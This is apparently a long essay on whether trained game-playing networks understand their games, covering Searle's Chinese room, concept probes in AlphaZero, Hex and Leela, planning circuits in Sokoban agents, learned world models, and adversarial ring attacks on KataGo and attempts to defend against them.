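Another response to Searle, known as the robot reply, is that a computer shut in a room can't understand its symbols, but one with a body that can sense and act in the world might. The philosopher Tim Crane, quoted in the New Statesman (2024), says that once the Chinese room has legs, a nose, hands and ears, it is less obvious that the system can't understand. Searle answered that a camera would only supply more symbols. The man in the room could receive the camera's output as digits on a paper tape, and processing them would give him more work without helping him understand.

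Suppose two robots contain the same network. One looks at a paper grid and draws crosses on it, and the other picks up numbered cards. Output 3 sends the first robot's pen to the top right square and makes the second robot pick up the card with a 6 on it. That is a good reason to say that the output stands for the square in the first robot and the card in the second, so there is a fact about which game each is playing. The man with the paper tape doesn't refute this, since he may again be only one component. Fodor made a similar point in his 1980 reply to Searle. He agreed that running a program is not sufficient but thought that the right causal connections to the world might be, though he admitted that nobody knew which connections those were.

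The network alone still doesn't determine which game is being played, since an engineer could swap the two robots' networks and both robots would carry on as before. A self-play agent in training has no camera, pen, paper or cards. It is connected only to a simulator that stores each position as a list of numbers. If the scoring code adds numbers, one could say that the agent plays the number game. But a programmer could equally write the code as a list of the eight winning sets of three slots, which fits both games and produces the same network in training. In that case, there may be no fact about which game the agent plays until someone attaches a display.

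### Whether the shared structure is enough

One can accept all this and still deny that anything is missing. On this view, noughts and crosses and the number game are one game in two notations, and asking which of them the network plays is like asking whether a chess program uses wooden or plastic pieces. The symbols' meaning is their place in the game's structure. Slot 5 belongs to four winning sets, the corners to three each and the other slots to two, and a program that uses these facts to choose its moves has all the content the game contains.

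Rapaport's *Syntactic semantics* argues, against Searle, that the interpretation needed to understand language is itself symbol manipulation. Rapaport also tells an anecdote about the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists discussing a molecular structure that puzzled them. De Bruijn thought they were talking about lattice theory, a branch of mathematics. He gave them a solution in those terms, and they understood it as chemistry. Rapaport asks whether they were all talking about the same thing.

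For the chemists the answer seems to be no, because they cared about a molecule and could test their conclusions on it. Players of the two games can also differ. Someone might play both for years without noticing that they match, and would learn something on seeing the magic square. That would be hard to explain if her thoughts in the two games had been the same all along. Her thoughts differed because she connected one game with seeing lines and the other with adding. The network has no such connections, so the claim that structure is all the content there is fits the network better than it fits her. (Wittgenstein's chess game translated into yells and stamping is a more extreme case, and depends on what it is to follow a rule.)

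Searle's two rooms also differ on the structural view. He denies that the man in the Chinese room could ever work out what the symbols mean, and for the word "hamburger" this is plausible, because nothing in the room connects it to hamburgers. A man who passed out symbols for noughts and crosses could get much further. If he also saw the opponent's replies and the result, he might notice that nobody uses a symbol twice, and that a game ends as soon as one side has all three members of one of eight sets. He could then find winning moves without the book. He wouldn't know whether people outside were drawing crosses or taking numbers, but it would be odd to say that he understood nothing of the game.

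### Whether self-play changes anything

Searle emphasises how much Deep Blue's programmers contributed. The machine examined 200 million positions per second, but people designed the function that scored them, which IBM said used about 8,000 factors. For example, they made it assign a low number to a position in which the machine had lost its queen. Searle concluded that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers. This argument doesn't apply to AlphaZero in this form, because no engineer told it what a queen is worth. Its programmers chose what the input grids and the final +1 stand for, and training produced everything in between.

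Searle's remarks on neural networks suggest how he would have replied. In 1990 he imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who each do the work of one part of a network, and said that none of them would understand Chinese and that the gym as a whole couldn't learn it either. In the 1999 review he added that an ordinary symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can. Learning is also a computation, so the man in the chess room could do it by hand. He could start with random numbers, use them to choose symbols for both sides, and adjust them by a formula whenever a sheet of paper came back marked +1 or −1. After enough games he would have written a winning rule book himself, but he might still have no idea that it was about chess.

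This reply is correct on the question of which game the symbols belong to, as the two identical training runs show. It is less convincing as an argument that a trained network's numbers are not about anything. In the worked example of AlphaZero's training, X won and the procedure moved the network's value estimate from 0.1 towards +1. It would have done so even if nobody had ever looked at the number. The estimate can therefore be wrong by a standard that operates within the system. Deep Blue had no such internal standard for the scores that engineers wrote by hand, so a score stayed the same until an engineer decided to change it.

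Searle could object that the +1 means "win" only to the programmers. That is true, but the value estimate still predicts the number that arrives when the game ends, and that number is the same in both readings of the game. He could also object that predicting a number is far from understanding. A weather station that corrects its own forecasts predicts numbers too, and few people would say it understands the weather. This second objection seems right, but it doesn't save the third premise, because Searle would be conceding that a program's states can be about something and disputing only whether that is enough for understanding.

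How much a game program's symbols mean to it depends on what the network has learned to compute between the input grids and the value estimate. The relabelling argument applies equally to a network that represents threats and to one that has only memorised positions, so telling them apart requires examining what each has learned. Searle also tied understanding to consciousness, which is a separate question.

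## Whether trained networks contain the concepts players use

Researchers examine a network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute between input and output, to tell whether the network represents threats or has memorised positions. They usually do this with a probe.

### How a probe works

Researchers first choose a concept and label a large set of positions according to whether it applies. They run the positions through the network without changing its weights and record the activations of one layer. Then they train a small formula to predict the labels from those activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the concept applies if the total is above a threshold. The researchers score the formula on positions they did not use to train it.

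Take the concept "the player to move can win at once". X is to move in these four positions:

```
      A               B               C               D
  X | X | .       . | . | .       X | . | .       . | X | .
  O | . | .       O | . | X       O | . | X       O | . | .
  . | O | .       . | O | X       . | O | .       . | O | X
```

X can win in A and B by taking the top right square, but has no winning move in C or D. A linear probe that reads the board directly gives each mark in each square a fixed number of points. A and B together contain the same marks in the same squares as C and D together, so the two pairs have the same total. Therefore no choice of points can put both A and B above the threshold and both C and D below it.

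Now suppose the network has a layer of eight units, one for each line on the board, and each unit computes this for its line:

max(0, crosses − noughts − 1)

In an unfinished game, the result is 1 if the line holds two crosses and an empty square, and 0 otherwise. A probe that adds the eight outputs and uses a threshold of 0.5 is right in every position. The board already determines whether X can win, and the layer puts that information into a form that a very simple formula can read. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the threats from the board by itself, and we would then learn nothing about the network from its success.

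Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Suppose the layers that choose the move ignore all eight units and rely on memorised positions. The probe would be just as accurate, but deleting the units wouldn't change any move. The researchers also choose the concept's name. In the number game, which matches noughts and crosses exactly, the same probe with the same weights detects whether a player can reach 15.

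### Human concepts in AlphaZero's chess network

McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained probes on AlphaZero's chess network. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, which has formulas for things like king safety and mobility, and wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. They computed each concept's value in positions from 100,000 human games, then trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in its million-step training run.

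For comparison, they trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. Many concepts were hard to read from either, and stayed hard to read from the network being trained until about 32,000 steps, when the scores began to rise quickly. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position reached an r² above 0.75 by the tenth layer after 64,000 steps. (An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and always guessing the average scores 0.) Most concepts became easier to read over the first ten layers and then levelled off. Whether the opponent threatens mate in one kept getting easier to read in later layers, a hint that the network looks ahead.

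The probes failed on some concepts, particularly ones about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that their method is partly to blame, because it penalised probes that drew on many activations, and information about pawns may be spread over more of them. Stockfish's measure of the balance of pieces became harder to read in the later layers of well-trained networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar decline in a different type of network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in deeper ones. Such a decline could mean that the later layers discard the concept after using it, or that they encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

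McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights that predicted it best were close to the values chess teachers give the pieces. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because having more pieces helps a player win. Any estimate that predicts results well will therefore correlate with the piece count, however the network computes that estimate.

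Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions of the network from different points in training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps valued the pieces only crudely and the version from 32,000 steps valued them soundly. Later versions were better at predicting which attacks on the king would succeed. The probes and the value estimates had suggested that the network learned these skills in much the same order.

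### AlphaZero's openings and human history

Human players also learned about chess in stages, and their opening moves reflect some of that history. McGrath and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely AlphaZero and human players spread their choices of first move. Choosing at random among White's 20 legal first moves gives an entropy of 4.32 bits.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network | 4.32 bits, like 20 equally likely moves | 2.86 bits, like about 7 |
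| Recorded human games | 0.33 bits (1400–1800), like about 1.3 | 1.87 bits (late twentieth century), like about 3.7 |

AlphaZero started by playing every opening move and then narrowed its choice, while people started almost exclusively with the king's pawn and gradually added alternatives. Part of this difference comes from the data, which include only 135 human games from the four centuries before 1800. The people in those games already played reasonably well, whereas AlphaZero's record begins with random play.

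The differences between AlphaZero's training runs are more informative. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, grandmasters consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two of four training runs produced networks that gave one reply about 90% of the probability, and the other two produced networks that favored the other reply about as strongly. But when McGrath and colleagues repeated their probing on a second run, the concepts had developed in nearly the same way as in the first. This suggests that the concepts come from chess itself, while the move preferences depend on chance differences in training.

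### Testing whether a network uses a concept

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Researchers would normally test for this by changing only one thing at a time, which is difficult in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that the opponent can capture but that also shields its own king. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, which changes two concepts at once. Editing the network's activations avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that never occurs in play and make its output meaningless.

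Lovering and colleagues combined probes with tests of behaviour to study Hex. They examined an agent that plays on a 9 × 9 board at 21 points in its training, using nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards to train and test the probes. The boards without the concept had the same numbers of pieces, but the pieces that would have formed the pattern were scattered at random.

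They also checked whether the probes might be learning the concepts by themselves, using a control task Hewitt and Liang had devised for language research. They shuffled the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved all the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex, and trained a second set of probes on the shuffled boards. They counted only the first set's accuracy above the second's as evidence about the network. Probes easily detected two concepts that involve "ladders", chains of forced moves along an edge, but did almost as well on the shuffled boards. Most of the other concepts passed the control.

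For the behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per concept on which the agent would win if it used the concept and lose if it didn't. In the bridge test, the only gap left in the agent's chain is a bridge, and the opponent attacks it by filling one of its two cells. By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts of this kind to win. A program assembled these boards and added random pieces, so the agent is unlikely to have won by memorising positions from self-play.

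The agent's scores on these tests began to rise before the probes' accuracy did, and they rose earlier with tree search than without it. Search apparently found the right replies by calculation, and training then built the concepts into the network. So for part of the training, the network and search together could use a bridge that the network did not yet represent clearly.

The agent did worse with *dead cells*, empty cells that can't affect the result no matter who fills them. At the end of training it still played in them in a quarter of the tests. Dead cells were also harder to detect with probes than the other concepts, which suggests that the network represents them poorly. The moves alone would be weaker evidence of this, because a wasted move doesn't change the reward when the game is already decided.

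Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not check whether the agent misplays the boards on which its network fails to represent the concept. The probes and the behavioural tests both succeed on average, but the experiment does not test whether the two results are linked.

### Concepts that the researchers did not choose

People chose all the concepts in these two studies, so a network could score well on them even if most of its computation involved something else. McGrath and colleagues suspected this was the case because their concepts seemed to explain mainly the earlier layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts without specifying them in advance.

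They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search favoured with inferior lines that it had also explored. They then looked for a vector *v*, a list with one weight for each activation and as few non-zero weights as possible, such that

v · z (favoured line) > v · z (inferior line)

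at each step, where *z* stands for the activations in one layer. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. The vector plays the same part as the weights of a linear probe, except that the search's preferences replace the human labels.

This produced many candidates, which Schut and colleagues reduced with two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to a weaker network. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only new concepts, defined as those whose vectors could be reconstructed better from activation patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. It removed 27.1% of the remainder. Because this definition of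 "new" is statistical, the ideas can still be partly familiar.

In one example, White moves a bishop to g5 and Black drives it away with a pawn move to h6. The bishop retreats to e3, where a grandmaster in the study had wanted to put it directly. White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, and stands better because the pawn move has weakened Black's king. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be lost.

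Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for that set, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

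| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The paper prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points beside it fits 7 of 16, as does the design of four puzzles per concept.)

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain could still be more than twice its standard error, but it is less certain than reported.

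Besides the small sample, the study used only four puzzles per concept before and four after, so one easy puzzle can look like learning. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have prompted the players to look for strange moves. In the experiment with the weaker network, they checked for a general effect of this kind by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. The grandmaster experiment had no control group. One that studied unrelated AlphaZero games between the two rounds would have helped to separate the explanations. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

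### From concepts to a grasp of the domain

A network that encodes and uses a concept could still lack a grasp of the domain, which also requires representing how such concepts relate to one another and to the result. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes two threats at once has a *fork* and wins, because the opponent can block only one of them. In the imagined layer of eight units, a fork would make two units output 1, each for a different empty square. A network might use each unit to find winning squares without treating two simultaneous threats as a won game, in which case it would have only a slight grasp of how its concepts relate.

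Lovering and colleagues found some evidence that the Hex network had learned something basic about how the game works, as well as a set of useful patterns. Hex is entirely about connecting neighbouring cells, but the network received the board as a plain list of cells, with nothing to indicate which ones touch. They compared the weights its first layer had learned for each cell. Three quarters of the way through training, the cells with the most similar weights were almost exactly the true neighbours.

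The chess example with the pawn on h6 is better evidence about AlphaZero's network and search together than about the network alone. This example, too, looks like a grasp of dependence, since it involves a "what if" question about a single pawn. But the answer came from AlphaZero's calculations, and a search can determine a pawn's effect by trying the moves.

If the grandmasters' improvement is real, it would mean that the positions the method chose have something in common that a person can learn, so the concept is more than an artefact of the mathematics. It wouldn't show that AlphaZero understands the concept, because people can learn general lessons from things that understand nothing, as a geologist does from a series of cliffs.

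The Hex agent wins on artificial boards, and separate chess runs arrive at the same concepts. A partial grasp of the domain explains these results better than memorised moves alone, though it is hard to judge how partial that grasp is. Strong Go programs handle many concepts correctly in ordinary positions and still have blind spots.

Experimenters could measure the connections between threats and results more directly by intervening on a network's activations, as they have begun to do with networks trained to predict legal Othello moves. In noughts and crosses, they could take a position where X has a fork and O is to move, and switch off the unit for one of the two threats. They would need a position where blocking the remaining threat would secure a draw if the other did not exist. If the network has connected threats with results, its value estimate for O should rise from near −1 to about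 0, and it should prefer that block.

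## Whether trained networks look ahead

AlphaZero tries out moves before choosing one, using search code that its programmers wrote. This doesn't show whether a trained network also looks ahead when the search is switched off. An agent that represents what its move will lead to can choose the move for its expected consequences, but an agent may also play the same move by mapping the position straight to it, without representing anything that comes after.

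X is to move in both of these positions:

```
      A               B
  X | O | .       X | . | .
  O | . | .       O | . | .
  X | . | .       X | . | O
```

In A, taking the centre creates a fork (two threats at once) and wins. In B, the centre makes a single threat and leads to a draw, while the top right square creates a fork. An agent that had learned the shortcut "with crosses in two corners on the same side, take the centre" would win A and miss the win in B. An agent that worked out O's possible replies would get both right, but an agent with a better shortcut or a table of stored moves would too, so researchers also examine what the network computes.

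### Future moves inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. They used only the network that proposes moves, without the engine's search. This network processes each position once, through 15 layers, and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It was trained to predict the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, but its training data did not include the lines of play behind those results.

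Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 chess puzzles. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The team counts each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, what it computes about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

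The network keeps a separate list of activations for each square, which makes this testable. For each puzzle, the team made a second version with one small change, such as an extra piece, that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed version, a technique called activation patching. Patching the square where the third move would land, in layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. By comparison, the largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

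They also traced how the information travels. Attention heads carry information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often carries it from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. In puzzles with longer solutions, the team stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of its future square. In the rook example, this would be like hiding what a rook on h4 attacks. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

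Finally, a probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, against 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

Disturbing the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. This fits less well with look-ahead, which in chess requires anticipating replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been obvious. They also tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

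In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined 609 puzzles in which two lines were about equally good and Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, as one would expect if the network weighs moves by where they lead. Probes also detected traces of the seventh move, but with low accuracy.

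The same study found that the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first piece has just landed. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head matters much. The layer 12 head also has more influence in puzzles that end in checkmate. This looks more like several specialised mechanisms than one general procedure for looking ahead.

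### How a Sokoban agent builds a plan

The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban has no opponent, so the agents learn by reinforcement learning without self-play. Their designers gave them no search code or world model. But their networks run the same three layers three times for every step and keep their activations from one step to the next, which gives a plan time to develop.

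Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted which side the agent would next step onto the square from. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first formed a direct route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one.

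Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read such plans without probes. The network they studied has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board, and 59 of them store parts of the planned routes. Here is a simplified example for an open corner of a level, with a box B and a target T:

```
   Level          "Down" channel     "Right" channel
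 B | . | .          1 | 0 | 0          0 | 0 | 0
 . | . | .          1 | 0 | 0          0 | 0 | 0
 . | . | T          0 | 0 | 0          1 | 1 | 0
```

The ones in the "down" channel mean that the agent will push the box down when it is on those squares, so the plan is down, down, right, right.

Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out from the network's weights how it builds a route:

1. The first layers activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
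2. Other weights extend each route one square at a time. If the "down" channel is active on a square, they activate it on the square below, where the box would be after the push. Mirror-image weights extend routes backwards from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and delete it, so that a different one can form.
4. If two routes for the same box remain, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When the team cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

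The weights in the second step encode how a push changes a box's position. They are part of a world model that the network learned, although its design did not require one.

Both teams edited plans to check that the agent uses them. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added activations that meant "never" along the short route and activations for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

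| What the edit changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edit in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The team edited only a few squares, and the network filled in the rest of the long route. The edits therefore changed the plan and not just the next move.

Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 route channels reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they erased only 37 of the route channels, chosen at random, the drop was still 41.3%.

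### How accurate learned world models are

MuZero has a world model by design, and its search relies on it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines this model in agents trained on the video game Breakout and two simple control tasks. It compares the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The further a policy departed from the one that had gathered the training data, the less accurately the model predicted its results. The network's move probabilities reduce the effect of these errors on the search by directing it towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

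In position B, a MuZero agent that had learned to take the top right square would have little recent experience of games in which X took the centre. Its model might be wrong about how those games continue. Because its search would rarely explore them, the agent could still play perfectly while giving bad answers to what-if questions about moves it doesn't make. AlphaZero's simulator, by contrast, applies the true rules to both moves.

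Jinke He and colleagues did not test MuZero on board games. In Go, searching with MuZero's learned model led to play as strong as searching with the true rules, so the model must have been good enough in the positions that strong play reaches.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that newer systems can also succeed with inaccurate models. They gave three systems a starting observation and a series of actions, then compared the internal states each model predicted with those the system computed from what really happened. A perfect model scores 100. In one task, a system called TD-MPC2 had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. One version received a single image and the true velocities, and another received the full physical state. They earned similar rewards, 865 and 878, but their predictions 30 steps ahead scored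 5 and 83.

With the same inputs, a system called LeWM scored 94 for its predictions but earned a reward of only 195. LeWM chooses its actions by planning with its model, and 30 steps are too few to plan the whole swing. TD-MPC2 also has a learned policy and value estimate, which may make up for a poor model.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples to the assumption that success requires an accurate model, and make no claim about all such systems. They generated the test actions at random, so some of the error may be the kind that He and colleagues found, which grows as behaviour departs from what the agent usually does.

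### Look-ahead or learned shortcuts

The results from Leela can also be explained without look-ahead. The network may have stored many patterns, one of which amounts to "a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4". The h4 square is part of that pattern, so disturbing it would make the knight move less likely. A probe could also detect the rook move, because it always accompanies the pattern. The network would then represent a future move without having worked out what follows from the sacrifice. Cruz says the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

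The heads that follow the movements of pieces are evidence against the crudest version of this explanation. They carry information about what a piece would attack from whatever square it lands on, so the network doesn't need a separate pattern for every square. However, the strong dependence on the type of position supports the explanation.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found look-ahead and cruder habits competing in the same network. They worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Patching the third move's square had much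 the same effect as before, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy. The network's value estimate was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose in 97% of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play. When they changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference affects the output. But with the same change, the network also solved about a third of another set of puzzles that no layer had solved before, and failed 129 puzzles that it had got right without the change. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so part of the gain may come from more aggressive play in general.

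To separate look-ahead from shortcuts, researchers need situations that combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. An agent that relies on learned patterns should fail there, while one that works out the effect of each move should still succeed, and do better with more time to compute. The Sokoban agents do well by this standard. When Bush and colleagues made their agent wait five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate. It also formed sensible plans in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared or disappeared partway through.

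Taufeeque and colleagues got a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level, but they first had to multiply by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, to keep such long routes stable. The learned procedure is therefore general, but training had tuned it to small boards. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, though its route channels don't appear to encode route length. Instead, the shorter route tends to connect a box to a target first, and the team used this to make the agent choose the longer one.

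For chess, Cruz proposes testing the network on slightly different rules. Leela has no input for rule changes, so a fair test would need a network trained with such an input. In noughts and crosses, the input could list which of the eight lines count as wins, and the experimenters could leave some combinations out of training. If the diagonal from the top left stops counting in position A, taking the centre makes only one threat. An agent that looks ahead should then rate the centre lower, even if it has never trained with that combination of lines, while one that relies on the old fork pattern should still take it.

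### From planning to a grasp of consequences

Looking ahead supports a claim about understanding if three things are true of the agent:

1. It represents what will happen after its move.
2. Its choice of move depends on that representation.
3. It derives the representation from how individual moves change the position, so that it can also get the consequences of unfamiliar moves right.

An agent like this can answer what-if questions through its behaviour, which is a large part of grasping the domain. The Sokoban agents meet all three conditions for one part of their game, how pushes move boxes. There is good evidence that Leela meets the first two in tactical puzzles, but the third is still in doubt. MuZero's search meets the first two by design, but results from He and colleagues count against the third for moves the agent seldom makes.

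The Sokoban network's route channels behave like Grimm's "mobile" map. If a new wall blocks a planned route, the negative activations delete that route and another forms. On Grimm's account this would be a real grasp of something, though a very narrow one, even if the network only spreads numbers across a grid. A plan that leads to the targets doesn't show that the agent represents filling them as one aim among others.

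Leela sometimes computes the winning line in a puzzle but plays a different move. This is a problem for the definition used so far, under which an agent grasps the domain only if it *uses* what it represents. A chess player who saw a winning sacrifice but lost her nerve would still have understood the position. It seems reasonable to treat Leela similarly and count the representation as used if it makes the correct move more likely, even when another influence decides the move. By that standard, Leela uses its look-ahead in these puzzles, because disrupting it makes the correct move even less likely.

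## Where strong programs fail and what the failures show

When Leela misses a winning sacrifice, it often fails to act on something its network represents. Other strong programs make mistakes in positions that a beginner can judge, which suggests that the representation itself is faulty or missing.

### Rings of stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. Players call these points liberties. In this small example X has built a ring, and its only liberty is the point in the middle:

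```
 . O O O .
 O X X X O
 O X . X O
 O X X X O
 . O O O .
```

O plays in the middle and captures all eight stones. A beginner can work this out by looking for empty points beside the ring, and the same method works when the ring winds across half the board.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, using large rings of stones with an opposing group inside. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The team trained an opponent, called an adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to beat this one player but not to play Go well, and it loses to amateurs.

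Go ends when both players pass, and their first adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. Human players would normally remove some of the adversary's stones as dead before counting, so these wins may look like a technicality. After the team added code that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found the ring strategy. The table shows its win rate as KataGo searched more, where a visit is one simulation.

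| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the patched program and the last two are for the original, which lost 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits. With that many visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo still missed the right move after a billion visits. In the games it lost, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

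Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. In ordinary play, the human needs the extra stones. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, and told reporters that he couldn't be confident of doing so consistently, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

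*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo's developer suspected the network uses a local procedure to judge whether a group will survive, and that this procedure breaks down on larger groups. For example, the network might pass a count of the liberties found so far from each stone to its neighbours. The count would stop at the ends of an open chain, but in a ring it would return to where it started and go round again, so the network could count the same two or three liberties repeatedly and reach a large total.

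A participant in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* objected that nobody had looked inside the networks and found such a procedure, or even a concept of living and dead groups. Wang and colleagues had looked briefly, comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which decided whether the ring was closed. The activations differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and later training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. These results narrow down where the fault is but don't show what the network computes there.

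The defeats are evidence against the claim that KataGo plays well against any opponent. They are also evidence that it doesn't fully grasp at least one basic part of Go, which is judging which groups will live. Its judgement agrees with the rules in positions that normally occur, but goes badly wrong when a group forms a closed loop. An amateur who counts liberties has a weaker but more general method.

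### Attempts to repair KataGo

If KataGo lost only because it had never met such rings, practice should help. Since December 2022, its developer has started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings in them. By May 2023 the network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But researchers then trained the adversary further, and the new versions beat KataGo again with slightly different rings.

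Tseng and colleagues tested two more defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the updated KataGo. In the other, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network instead combines information from neighbouring points step by step. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and of *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

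| Defended program | New attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (at 100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | – | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | – | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

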